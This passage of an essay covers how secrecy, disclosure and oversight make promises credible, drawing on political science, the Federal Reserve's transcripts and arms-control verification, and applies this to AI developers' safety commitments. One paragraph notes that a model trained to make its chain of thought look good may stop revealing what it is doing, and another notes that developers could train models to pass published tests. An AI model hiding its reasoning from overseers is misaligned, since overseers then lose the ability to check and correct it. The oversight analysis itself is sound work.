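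The audience need not be the public. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that an autocrat faces audience costs if the elites around him can coordinate to remove him and foreigners can see that they might. In her analysis of militarized disputes, most kinds of autocracy made threats as effectively as democracies did. The exceptions included personal dictatorships, whose rulers control the careers and often the lives of anyone who might organise against them. A party committee can therefore make a ruler's word more credible while ordinary citizens see nothing at all. (Whether a company's directors or investors could do the same for a chief executive depends on what they know and whether they can act together.)

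The historical critics have the stronger case, at least about the size of the effect. The public sometimes dislikes a broken threat for its own sake, but seldom enough to outweigh its opinion of the policy. Public accountability therefore gives some protection to a promise that most people favoured before it was made, but very little to an unpopular one.

### The case for threatening in private

Shuhei Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) argues that private threats can be effective because the target of a threat also has an audience. A public threat makes it harder for the threatening leader to retreat, but it also makes it harder for the target to give in, since the target's own voters or generals are watching. A private threat is less credible because the leader who makes it can back down more easily, but the target needs less persuading because it can concede without humiliation. In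 Kurizaki's model, these two effects can balance, so that a private threat of limited credibility works as well as a fully credible public one, with less risk of a war that neither side wanted.

American presidents often seem to prefer discretion. Baum's *Going Private* (2004) examined American behaviour in international crises from 1946 to 1994 and found that presidents were less likely to speak publicly when the national interests at stake were modest. Baum argues that public scrutiny makes a bad outcome more politically damaging, and that a leader cannot be sure how voters will react once he has engaged them.

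Private promises can work for similar reasons. In October 1962 Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey within a few months, provided that Moscow kept the arrangement secret. Appearing to trade them for the Soviet missiles in Cuba would have hurt the president politically at home. The Soviet government could not appeal to American voters if the promise failed, but it could check whether the missiles were still there, and they were gone by the following April. Third parties cannot check a promise they don't know about, and Turkey was not told of this one even though the missiles were on its territory.

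### An opponent who knows more than the public

Kenneth Schultz, another American political scientist, thought that foreign governments learn more from the opposition than from the voters. Opposition leaders want office, and they tend to know more than foreigners do because some of them sit on committees, have been ministers or hear from officials. They can gain by opposing a government that is bluffing or heading into a war that will go badly. But opposing a government that means what it says and is likely to win will make them unpopular, so they support it. A foreign government can learn a good deal from this support because the opposition would rather have refused it. A government that expects the opposition to expose a bluff will also bluff less.

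Schultz tested whether democratic institutions mainly inform other states about leaders' intentions or mainly restrain leaders by making war politically risky. If they mainly restrain leaders, targets of threats should resist democracies more often than they resist nondemocracies, because they expect democracies not to follow through. If they mainly inform, targets should resist democracies less often. In disputes between 1816 and 1980, targets did resist democracies less often, but this is not conclusive because democracies may also be better at choosing whom to threaten.

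Suez fits Schultz's account better than Fearon's. The Labour Party attacked the ultimatum as soon as Eden issued it. According to Mohammed Heikal, an adviser to President Nasser of Egypt, Nasser saw film of a huge antiwar rally in London and dropped his plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war. Eden's accountability to the public made his threat less credible because it let Nasser see that Britain was divided.

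But Labour had not seen the agreement that Britain, France and Israel had signed at Sèvres, and when it asked about collusion, Eden denied in the House of Commons that he had known Israel would attack. Labour could show how much support the policy had, but it could not confirm the collusion that the government had hidden.

Access also does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Before the Senate voted in October 2002 to authorise war against Iraq, senators could read a classified intelligence estimate that included some agencies' dissents about Iraq's weapons programmes. The Washington Post reported in 2004, citing congressional aides, that no more than six senators had read beyond its five-page summary. Many Democrats voted for the war. Their votes correctly signalled to Iraq that the American threat was serious, as Schultz's theory would predict, but gave the public no reliable information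 about the weapons. A political rival's endorsement is evidence about a disputed fact only if the rival has investigated it and would gain from saying that the government was wrong.

### Parliament and the king's debts

Opposition parties and voters can embarrass a government that breaks its word, and a legislature may be able to stop it from doing so. Lenders in seventeenth-century England had good reason to want such a check, because the king could break his promise to repay them. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on much of the money he had borrowed from London's bankers, and no court could make him pay on time.

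In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that the revolution of 1688 made the English crown's promises to repay its loans credible. Afterwards the crown could not raise taxes or alter the terms of a loan without Parliament, which assigned particular taxes to paying the interest and gained the right to audit spending. Judges no longer served at the king's pleasure. Many members of Parliament had lent money or had friends who had, so a king who wanted to default would need the agreement of people who would lose by it.

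The public debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697. North and Weingast also show that the interest rate on the government's long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to about 8 per cent by the end of the decade and 3 per cent in the 1730s. They took this as a sign that lenders believed the new promises.

In *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006), Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for about four decades after the Glorious Revolution, rising with wars and political instability. The rates also moved together with Dutch ones, which suggests that some of the later fall in rates had little to do with Parliament. The growth in borrowing is ambiguous too. England was at war with France from 1689 and badly needed money, and lenders' willingness to lend at 14 per cent does not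 show that they felt safe.

Still, creditors lent far more than they had ever lent the Stuart kings, and the constraint seems to have been real, though they were slow to believe in it. The exiled Stuarts might have returned and repudiated the debt, and their supporters rebelled as late as 1745. Creditors could read the new laws at once, but they had to wait to see whether the arrangement would survive and whether Parliament would keep paying. If this is typical, new institutions will not make a promise fully credible immediately.

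Lenders did all this without hearing Parliament's debates. The House of Commons treated printing them as a breach of privilege and only stopped enforcing the rule in the 1770s. Lenders could see the statutes, the taxes and whether their interest was paid. Members of Parliament had to know what the crown was doing, and they saw the accounts and could refuse their consent. The lenders who relied on them mostly needed to know that members had the power to refuse.

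### Secrets that someone can examine later

Legislatures find it harder to oversee espionage and military plans, which may be useless once public. Michael Colaresi's *Democracy Declassified* (2014) argues that a democracy can keep such secrets and still hold the executive to account if it has institutions for retrospective oversight. The executive acts in secret, but legislators can investigate later, the press can publish what it finds, and freedom-of-information laws eventually open the files. An official who expects someone to read the file later has less reason to hide corruption or failure behind a claim of national security. Citizens who know this have more reason to trust the official in the meantime. Comparing democracies, Colaresi reports that stronger oversight was associated with more public support for defence spending and better results in international disputes.

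This evidence covers fairly few countries, and they differ in wealth, alliances and much else besides oversight, so it is hard to tell how much oversight contributed. The argument also holds only if the overseers can still punish someone. A president who leaves office before the records are released risks only his reputation. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church exposed assassination plots that the CIA had pursued against foreign leaders around 1960. By then the presidents who had held office during the plots were dead. In the inequality p × L > G, later disclosure can bring p, the chance of proof, close to 1, but delay can shrink L, the loss, to very little. Oversight within months, by people who can cut a budget or dismiss an official, is therefore much more useful to anyone relying on a promise than a full archive released thirty years later.

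Dennis Thompson argues in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that democracy requires the public to be able to judge policies, but that some policies a democratic public might want will fail if the public knows about them. He allows secrecy in such cases only if citizens and their representatives can judge the policy of keeping secrets. For example, they can debate in public how long files should stay closed or which committee may see them. He rules out secrets whose existence is also secret, because nobody outside can then ask whether they are justified.

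Thompson's condition rules out a good deal of secrecy. A government might meet it by telling its citizens that it has a classified programme, what kind of programme it is and who reviews it. The Italian cabinet that signed the Treaty of London in 1915 did not meet it, because it did not tell parliament that the treaty existed. The condition also rules out letting an official decide alone, under rules that only officials have read, that an embarrassing document is too dangerous to release.

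### Who has to see what

None of these mechanisms requires the public to see how a government reaches its decisions. Audience costs come closest to needing only a visible promise and a visible breach, but someone still has to report the breach. For this reason, Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that the theory implicitly requires a free press. If a leader says that circumstances have changed, the public can see the breach but cannot tell whether to forgive it. Slantchev (2006) builds this problem into the theory in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*. He traces audience costs to citizens' ability to punish policies they would reject if they knew as much as the leader, and asks how well citizens can identify such policies using information from imperfect media and from politicians with an interest in misleading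 them.

The other mechanisms avoid this difficulty by letting someone other than the public see more. In Schultz's account, the opposition needs to know enough about the government's intentions, while they still matter, to tell a bluff from a real threat. A legislature that controls money needs access to the accounts and a veto. In Colaresi's account, overseers need the record of the decision itself, but they can see it later. In each case, the public can rely on what these people do without seeing the same information, if it has reason to think they would object to a breach and are able to.

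A developer that promises not to train past level T without safeguards S, except in an emergency, could meet Thompson's condition in the same way. The public would need to know beforehand that the developer had kept the right to make exceptions and who would review them, but it would not need to see the test results or memos behind an exception.

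## What is lost when deliberations are opened to view?

The overseers Colaresi describes read the record of a decision after the event. This only works if the people who made the decision argued honestly and wrote down their arguments, and people who expect others to read the record may do neither. Critics of openness usually worry that enemies or competitors will use what they learn, but the concern about honesty applies even if no enemy is listening.

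### When watching makes advice worse

In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), the economist Andrea Prat asks when an employer does better by not watching an employee. In Prat's model, it helps the employer to see how a decision turned out, but also seeing what the decision was can do harm, because employees who want to look able may do what people expect of an able person and ignore what they know.

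Prat's numerical example can be retold with fund managers. Each year a manager puts an investor's money into either a technology company or a railway, and each is the better choice in half of all years. Half of managers are able and half are poor, and they don't know which they are. When technology is the better choice, an able manager always has a hunch for technology. When the railway is better, an able manager's hunch is equally likely to favor either company, as a poor manager's is every year.

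If the investor sees only whether the choice was right, managers do best by following their hunches. Able managers are right 75 per cent of the time and poor ones 50 per cent. Since a manager is equally likely to be either, the investor gets the right choice 62.5 per cent of the time. A right choice also raises the investor's estimate of the chance that the manager is able from 50 to 60 per cent.

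Now suppose the investor also sees which company the manager chose. If managers still followed their hunches, choosing the railway in a technology year would reveal a poor manager, since an able one never makes that mistake. Choosing technology in a technology year would raise the investor's estimate of the chance that the manager is able from 50 per cent to two-thirds. In a railway year, either choice would leave it at 50 per cent. Choosing technology can therefore only help a manager's reputation, so even managers with a hunch for the railway choose technology. The investor now gets the right choice only half the time and learns nothing about who is able.

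Disclosing decisions does not always do this harm. If able managers also recognised railway years at least three times in four, managers would go on following their hunches, and the investor would learn more by seeing their choices. Prat also shows that conformity is easier to prevent when results are easier to see, because only the fear of visible failure deters it. This suggests that decisions should stay confidential until their consequences are known. Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, releases the working papers behind a decision only once the government has implemented it.

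The investor always gains by looking once the manager has chosen, so confidentiality also depends on a credible commitment. She has to promise beforehand not to look, and in Prat's model this promise matters most when she would learn most by breaking it.

Prat cites evidence that American pension funds, whose sponsors discuss strategy with their managers, earned less on shares than mutual funds, whose investors mostly looked at yearly returns. This fits the model, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways. In 1974 the US Supreme Court accepted a similar idea, that officials who expect publication may "temper candor with a concern for appearances". It still ordered President Nixon to hand over his tapes, because prosecutors needed them for a criminal trial.

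### Negotiating in front of an audience

David Stasavage (2004) argues in *Open-door or closed-door?* that open bargaining also encourages representatives to posture. Because people at home can't be sure that their representative shares their aims, the representative tries to prove it by taking a harder line than the situation justifies, which makes the talks more likely to fail.

John Fingleton and Michael Raith reach a similar result in *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, where negotiators differ in how well they can judge what the other side will accept, rather than in loyalty. If the people they represent can watch, the less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively to look skilled, which causes delays and breakdowns. They have less reason to do this behind closed doors, where only the outcome is visible.

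Both models describe the kind of harm from openness that Bentham challenged his opponents to find, and Italy's public campaign for Fiume is arguably a real example. Two developers negotiating a joint limit on training would face the same problem if their investors and employees could watch the talks. Neither model is a reason to hide the agreement once the developers have signed it.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

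The best evidence on open deliberation comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, the nineteen Federal Reserve officials who set American interest rates. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and kept typed transcripts. Members believed that the staff erased the tapes afterward, and most did not learn of the transcripts until October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members assumed it would publish future ones too.

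Researchers have nearly verbatim records of the Federal Open Market Committee's meetings from before and after its members knew that outsiders would read them. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2004), in *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent*, tested this by measuring how often members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposals. The published version of their study covers 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997. After 1993, members dissented less in discussion, both about the interest rate and about which way policy should lean in future. In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, they added that members had often spoken off the cuff and interrupted each other before 1993, and had since used prepared statements more.

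Comparing meetings before and after publication began can mislead, because the economy also changed. Inflation was low and steady for much of the 1990s, so members may have had less to disagree about. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) addressed this by comparing newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. The state of the economy affects the discussion for everyone, but publication should affect newcomers more because they still have reputations to make. The study covers 149 meetings from 1987 to 2006 and uses software to sort members' statements by topic.

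The study also separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members presented views of the economy that they had spent weeks preparing. In the second, Greenspan set out the policy he favoured and the others responded. After 1993, newcomers used more numbers and covered more topics than veterans in the first part. In the second part, they interrupted less, kept to a narrower range of topics and used less dissenting language. Publication seems to have made newcomers prepare better and conform more.

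To see which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues measured how far each member's choice of topics influenced what others talked about afterwards. Newcomers became more influential, particularly with Greenspan, so the researchers concluded that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. However, greater influence over the topics discussed does not show that decisions improved.

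Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to assess the quality of the decisions. They fitted a model of members' information, preferences and concern for reputation to 5,570 policy recommendations made between 1970 and 2008. They too found less disagreement after 1993. Governors' rate of disagreement with the chair fell by about 10 percentage points, from 29 per cent, and regional presidents' rate fell by less than half as much. Yet they estimate that transparency made members more likely overall to recommend the right policy. It led to more errors in booms but fewer in recessions, mainly because members suppressed their own biases to look competent and impartial. This estimate depends on the model, since nobody can directly observe which recommendations were right.

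Their results also show something like the posturing Stasavage describes. Regional presidents responded more to unemployment in their own districts once they knew that their remarks would become public. The model suggests that large differences between regions then led to more policy errors.

Publishing transcripts of meetings also gives people a reason to settle arguments beforehand. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that the chairman used to visit the other governors one by one in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues doubt that such visits explain their findings, because the findings are stronger for the regional presidents alone, who work outside Washington. But the transcripts certainly don't contain the whole discussion, and the formal votes reveal even less. Between 1970 and 2008, members departed from the final decision in 22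 per cent of spoken recommendations but only 7 per cent of votes. The University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) still describes a committee that has pervasive disagreements but usually presents a united front.

Greenspan was therefore partly right. Debate became more scripted and less frank, but the committee doesn't seem to have made worse decisions as a result.

### What follows for a promise about safety

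The Fed promises to keep inflation low, and anyone can judge whether it is keeping that promise by looking up prices and the interest rate, without reading a transcript. Outsiders have much less evidence for judging the promise about capability level T and safeguards S. If the developer's staff wrongly decide that a model is below T, there may be no accident, or none that anyone can trace to the decision. By Prat's reasoning, this is a bad situation for publishing deliberations, because staff have little reason to fear that events will prove them wrong.

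Staff who know their deliberations will be opened to view may tailor what they write to the readers they expect. If they expect safety campaigners to read the record, they may warn about every model, which would leave outsiders unable to tell a serious warning from a routine one. If they are more worried about investors or a future lawsuit, they may leave the warnings out.

Publication improved the prepared part of the Fed's meetings and did most of its damage in the spontaneous part, which suggests a compromise. A developer could disclose the material that staff prepare beforehand, such as test results and written analyses, and keep the argument that follows confidential. The Bank of England adopted a version of this after Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, reviewed its practices in 2014. After eight years, it publishes transcripts of the meeting where members state their decisions, but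 not of their earlier discussions. Hays reports in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes* that Meade expects Warsh to seek more open debate in the Fed's meetings too.

### The case for opening all of the research

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, would go much further. Its Plan A, which accompanies the scenario AI 2040, is an arms control agreement under which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI. The group recommends "total research transparency", meaning that everyone could see almost anything an AI researcher could see, such as training code or experimental results, and anyone could pay to run the same experiments.

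An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, supports the idea in the blog Planned Obsolescence. The employee draws on METR's work on a report about the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to show in advance how each question it asked the companies bore on that risk, so it could not simply ask them to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. A friend of the employee compared the process to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

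With open research, outsiders would not have to guess beforehand which facts would matter. They could also judge whether developers were keeping vague promises. Many developers intend not to put "too much training pressure" on a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, because a model trained to make its reasoning look good may stop revealing what it is doing. Outsiders can't tell from a questionnaire whether the pressure is too much. Researchers at rival companies could form a view if they could see the training, and competition would give them a reason to object if they thought the developer had gone too far.

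The AI Futures Project compares this scheme with three more restrictive ones. Under all four, customers could still use AI models, the models' weights would stay secure, and both governments could see enough to check compliance with the agreement.

| Scheme | Who sees new methods and experiments | How soon | Share of new methods likely to leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | Almost immediately | About 67% |
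| Filtered transparency | Researchers and US and Chinese auditors inside a secure area; others read redacted reports | Immediately for auditors; for others, once both governments approve a report | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who stay on site and cannot send information out | Immediately inside; not at all outside | About 14% |
| Ban on large-scale AI research | Nobody, since no such research takes place; inspectors check that computers are not doing it | Not applicable | None |

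The percentages are the group's very rough guesses, and it notes that it lacks security expertise. The first is below 100% because some progress comes from better training data, part of which would stay secret.

Total research transparency would rely on two kinds of data centre. Some would only run approved models for customers, whose ordinary conversations could remain private. The others would handle training and experiments, and American and Chinese monitors there would make sure that the companies logged everything. The weights and other sensitive material would go into a database that no human could look inside. Code, prompts and the reasoning of AI systems would go into another, and anyone could request its contents. Only about one megabyte of data a second could leave the site, and all of it would be copied to a public record. At that speed, a thief would need more than eleven days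 to take out a terabyte.

### Rivals, thieves, tests and blank pages

Open research would help competitors. A company that publishes a method loses its lead and its trade secret protection, and a hidden project in another country can copy the method without joining the agreement. Planned Obsolescence concedes that governments would have to force powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

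The AI Futures Project replies that many methods will leak anyway, and that sharing them removes a reason to race, because a company would gain little from a risky new technique if its competitors could use it the same week. The group also wants the agreement to limit how many new methods companies develop. It considers badly informed regulation a greater danger than hidden projects.

This reply depends heavily on the rest of Plan A. If all developers publish and both governments limit training, nobody gains much by copying. A single developer that published its methods today would help its rivals without learning anything about theirs. The argument therefore applies to a joint agreement and gives an individual company little reason to publish first.

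Disclosure could also help thieves. Locking up the weights protects the finished model, but a thief who knows the methods may need fewer chips to build a similar one, and published code may reveal weaknesses in the system that guards the weights. Outsiders who read the code can also find and report flaws, which helps if the developer can fix them quickly. But the developer can't take back a method once a rival has learned it.

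Published tests are also easier to game. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass, either deliberately or by accident if the questions end up in its training data. Under total research transparency, outsiders could see much of the training data and look for this. The AI Futures Project adds that a developer that cheated could not predict which analyses members of the public would run on the logs, whereas it might learn the habits of a few overworked auditors. When outsiders have less access, it is safer for an outside tester to keep the questions secret until after the test.

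Finally, staff may stop writing things down. The AI Futures Project accepts a version of this objection, which it calls "safety theater". Researchers might avoid studying how models misbehave if they could not keep embarrassing results private. The group says showing results only to auditors and other companies would reduce this problem, but it still prefers full openness.

The Fed's experience makes this objection hard to dismiss, but it applies much more to deliberation than to research. However nervous its staff are, a developer cannot train a large model without code, data and machines that keep logs, whereas it can easily make a decision without writing a memo. Total research transparency would therefore reveal a great deal about whether a developer had trained past T, but perhaps little about why the chief executive allowed it.

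### Delays, redactions and seals

Several designs keep some of the benefits of disclosure with fewer of its drawbacks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposed that developers tell the public when a model first reaches a major new capability, without explaining how they achieved it. A government institute could make the announcement without naming the company. Developers would also publish their arguments that a model is safe, with sensitive parts removed. These disclosures would give competitors far less than the code would, although knowing that a capability is possible can be useful to them.

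Delay is the simplest way to protect information that loses its value quickly, such as a training method that may be worth little to competitors after two years. It protects frankness less well. The Fed withheld its transcripts for five years, and members still changed how they spoke, because their careers lasted longer than that. Delay also weakens enforcement, as it did when the Church committee investigated the CIA. A developer could use different delays for different material, perhaps releasing test results within days and methods after a year or two, much as the Fed publishes minutes after three weeks and transcripts after five years.

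Redaction lets outsiders see most of a document, but they can't tell whether a blacked-out line conceals a trade secret or a broken commitment. In METR's project, the companies decided what to remove. Redactions are more believable if an independent reviewer has read the full text and confirms that each one was necessary. A METR employee expects that a realistic system will rely on outside auditors, preferably ones embedded in the companies.

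A sealed record is one that outsiders read only after a specific event, such as an accident or a court order. Cockpit voice recorders, for example, tape the pilots' conversation, and American investigators listen to it after a crash. The investigators can publish a transcript of the relevant parts, but the law forbids them to release the recording. Pilots know that outsiders will probably never hear a recording of an ordinary flight, so they have less reason to watch their words.

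Crashes are hard to hide, but a breach of a promise about T and S may not be hard to hide. If inspectors open the records only after a visible disaster, a developer can break its promise without being caught as long as nothing goes wrong. Inspectors could therefore also open some records at random. Suppose one of a developer's fifty sealed records in a year shows an improper exception. Inspectors who open five have a 10 per cent chance of finding it, and those who open eleven have a 22 per cent chance. Only the larger sample passes the 20 per cent mark at which a breach stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example. The developer must not be able to choose which records inspectors open, or to rewrite them beforehand.

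### Proving later what was decided

A cryptographic hash can prevent the rewriting. It turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, which is 64 letters and digits long for SHA-256, a widely used hash function. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to find two files that give the same string.

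A developer could use it as follows when its chief executive lets a training run continue without safeguards S:

1. Staff write a record of the decision, including the test results, the reasons and any objections.
2. They add a long random number to the file. Without it, a rival who suspected that the record was short and predictable could hash likely versions, such as "exception granted" and "exception refused", and see which one matched.
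3. They run the complete file through the hash function and publish the resulting string that day, somewhere the developer cannot alter it later, such as in a newspaper. They keep the file itself confidential.
4. If an inspector or court later asks for the record, the developer hands over the file with its random number.
5. The inspector runs the file through the same function. If the result matches the published string, the file existed on the day of publication and nobody has changed it since.

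Publishing the hash reveals only that a record of something exists. This protects the developer's secrets, but it also prevents the hash from making a hidden promise credible, just as a hidden bet could not sway Schelling's seller.

A matching hash also does not show that the record is true or complete. A dishonest developer could hash one memo that grants the exception and another that refuses it, then produce whichever was more convenient. To make this harder, an agreement could require the developer to number its records and include in each the hash of the previous one. The developer could not then add, remove or reorder old records without producing hashes that differed from the published ones. The agreement should also treat a missing record as a breach, or the developer could claim to have lost it.

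Hashing does little to encourage frankness, since staff know someone may open the file. It also can't preserve what nobody wrote down. If the chief executive grants the exception in an unrecorded phone call, inspectors will have to find the breach in the training log.

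## Can a promise be checked without seeing the decisions behind it?

Inspectors can look for the effects of a decision without knowing how an organisation reached it, as arms control inspectors have always done. The United States and the Soviet Union did not show each other their cabinet papers, so they limited things that inspectors, satellites or spies could count. Some of these agreements worked well for years, but there have been few of them because even an inspection that doesn't examine deliberations can reveal too much.

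### The transparency-security trade-off

The world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on armed forces in 2016. Rivals could save much of this money by agreeing on limits, and each could prove compliance by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states hardly ever do this because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating also see things that would help their own government in a war, such as weak defences or empty ammunition stores. A state may therefore refuse inspection even if it does not intend to cheat.

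In their model, one state could arm in secret and another monitors it. In each period, a secret weapons programme costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitoring state still detects the attempt with probability τ. If it succeeds, everyone sees the new weapons at once. Either way, the cheating state loses the reward R that it was getting for compliance, but success also brings a gain of W compared with having no deal. Leaving aside the discount on future payoffs, the state complies if

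(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × R ≥ λ × W − k

Suppose k is 1, λ is 20 per cent, R is 10 and W is 30. The right-hand side is then 5, and the state complies if τ is at least 37.5 per cent. If the weapons are more valuable and W is 50, τ has to reach 87.5 per cent. Monitoring doesn't have to be perfect in either case, but it has to be much better when there is more to gain.

There is also an upper limit on τ, above which the monitoring state has learned so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. If that limit is 60 per cent, a deal is possible when W is 30 but not when W is 50. Coe and Vaynman show that without this limit the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

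Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors until shortly before the American invasion of 2003. To confirm that the programmes had ended, inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons. But that office also guarded Saddam's life, the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without this trade-off between proving compliance and protecting Saddam. That is hard to know, since Washington wanted him gone for other reasons too, but recordings of his meetings show that he and his officials discussed the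 danger from inspections.

The trade-off also helps explain which weapons states agree to limit. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They could not agree on limits for armies or aircraft, since a country could quickly turn reservists into soldiers and airliners into bombers, and only inspectors could have kept track. Britain refused to admit inspectors because its ministers feared that France would discover the "bareness of the cupboard" and stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

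### Missiles at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 succeeded because the negotiators found a less revealing way to inspect. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Their mobile launchers could move at night, so satellites could not reliably count the missiles. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting any missile facility at any time. American officials later realised they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into some of the most secret American factories.

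Inspectors could check compliance with the 1987 INF Treaty without knowing what American or Soviet generals had said about giving up their missiles. The treaty let each country keep up to 30 inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, for up to 13 years. Because Votkinsk still produced a permitted long-range missile that closely resembled a banned one, the Americans installed an X-ray machine at the gate. It showed enough of a missile inside its canister to tell the two types apart, but not enough to reveal how the permitted one worked. Each country could also inspect the other's declared bases at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. By the middle of 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

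Soviet politics had changed too. Coe and Vaynman report that the Soviet leadership came to see its military's objections to inspection as an attempt to hide waste and incompetence. According to New Books Network's summary of her 2026 book, Vaynman has since argued that changes of leadership and other domestic upheavals can make arms control between enemies possible.

Monitoring at the factory gates under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a new missile with a banned range. American intelligence had discovered the missile without inspectors, but detecting it was not enough to save the treaty. Russia denied the charge, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

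### Warheads under covers

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each of them to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also limited each to 800 launchers and bombers in total, whether or not they were ready for use. Twice a year the two governments exchanged lists of these weapons and their locations, and they notified each other when weapons moved.

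Each government could also make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts first declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors then chose a missile to check. The hosts covered its warheads so the inspectors could count them but not study their design. Because the hosts made their declaration before they knew which missile would be checked, any false count was risky. By early 2023 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

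Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia formally closed its sites to inspectors in August 2022, officially because Western sanctions had made it impossible for Russian inspectors to reach American sites, according to TASS's *FACTBOX*. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The next day the Kremlin said that both countries saw a need for quick talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue on a successor.

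New START inspectors counted warheads on missiles, but a treaty that limited warheads in storage would need a way to tell a real warhead from a dummy without revealing its design. One solution is an information barrier, a sealed device that measures an object's radiation and shows only a green or a red light. But the owner has to trust that the device does not store secrets, and the inspector has to trust that the owner has not rigged it. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge check, which proves a claim without revealing anything else. Suppose a beam of neutrons passing through a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to one detector. The owner secretly preloads that detector with 700 counts, and preloads every other detector with whatever number would bring its total to 1,000. A genuine warhead then produces a uniform image that reveals nothing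 about the design, whereas a dummy leaves visible differences. To stop the owner from preparing special detectors for a dummy, the inspector chooses at random which preloaded set to use on the object and which on a warhead known to be genuine. Researchers have tried the method on simple metal shapes, but no treaty uses it.

### Germs and the problem of purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, has no inspectors. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, this is because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them, and because effective checks might have exposed the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology companies. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

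The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Western governments suspected a programme but did not grasp its size until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

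Inspectors would have made the deception harder, but they would have had trouble proving it. The convention bans germs in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so whether a country has breached it depends partly on what the germs are for. A tank that grows anthrax for vaccine research can also grow it for a bomb. British and American experts who visited four of the institutes in 1991 saw equipment that was hard to reconcile with peaceful research, and their hosts still denied everything. People who had worked in the programme provided much better evidence of its purpose.

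### South Africa and the missing bomb

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It then had to declare all its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors could weigh and test what it declared, but they also had to consider whether it had kept back enough uranium for another bomb. This is a clear example of the completeness problem, because no measurement of the declared uranium could show whether there was more.

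South Africa gave the inspectors years of operating records from the plant that had produced its bomb-grade uranium, which was more than its agreement required. They used these to estimate how much uranium the plant could have made and compared the result with the declared stock. After President F. W. de Klerk revealed in March 1993 that the country had built bombs, they also examined records of the dismantling, interviewed former staff and visited the unused test shafts. That September the agency reported that the plant's possible output was consistent with the declaration, and that it had found no sign that anything was missing.

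Such an estimate has a margin of error, so it could not prove that there was no seventh bomb. It was convincing because South Africa's records agreed with physical evidence and with what its staff said, and because the government had little left to protect. South Africa had already shredded most of its technical documents on the weapons themselves, but the inspectors did not need them. Production records are better evidence that a declaration is complete than minutes of the meetings that ordered the production.

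### Checking AI from the chips up

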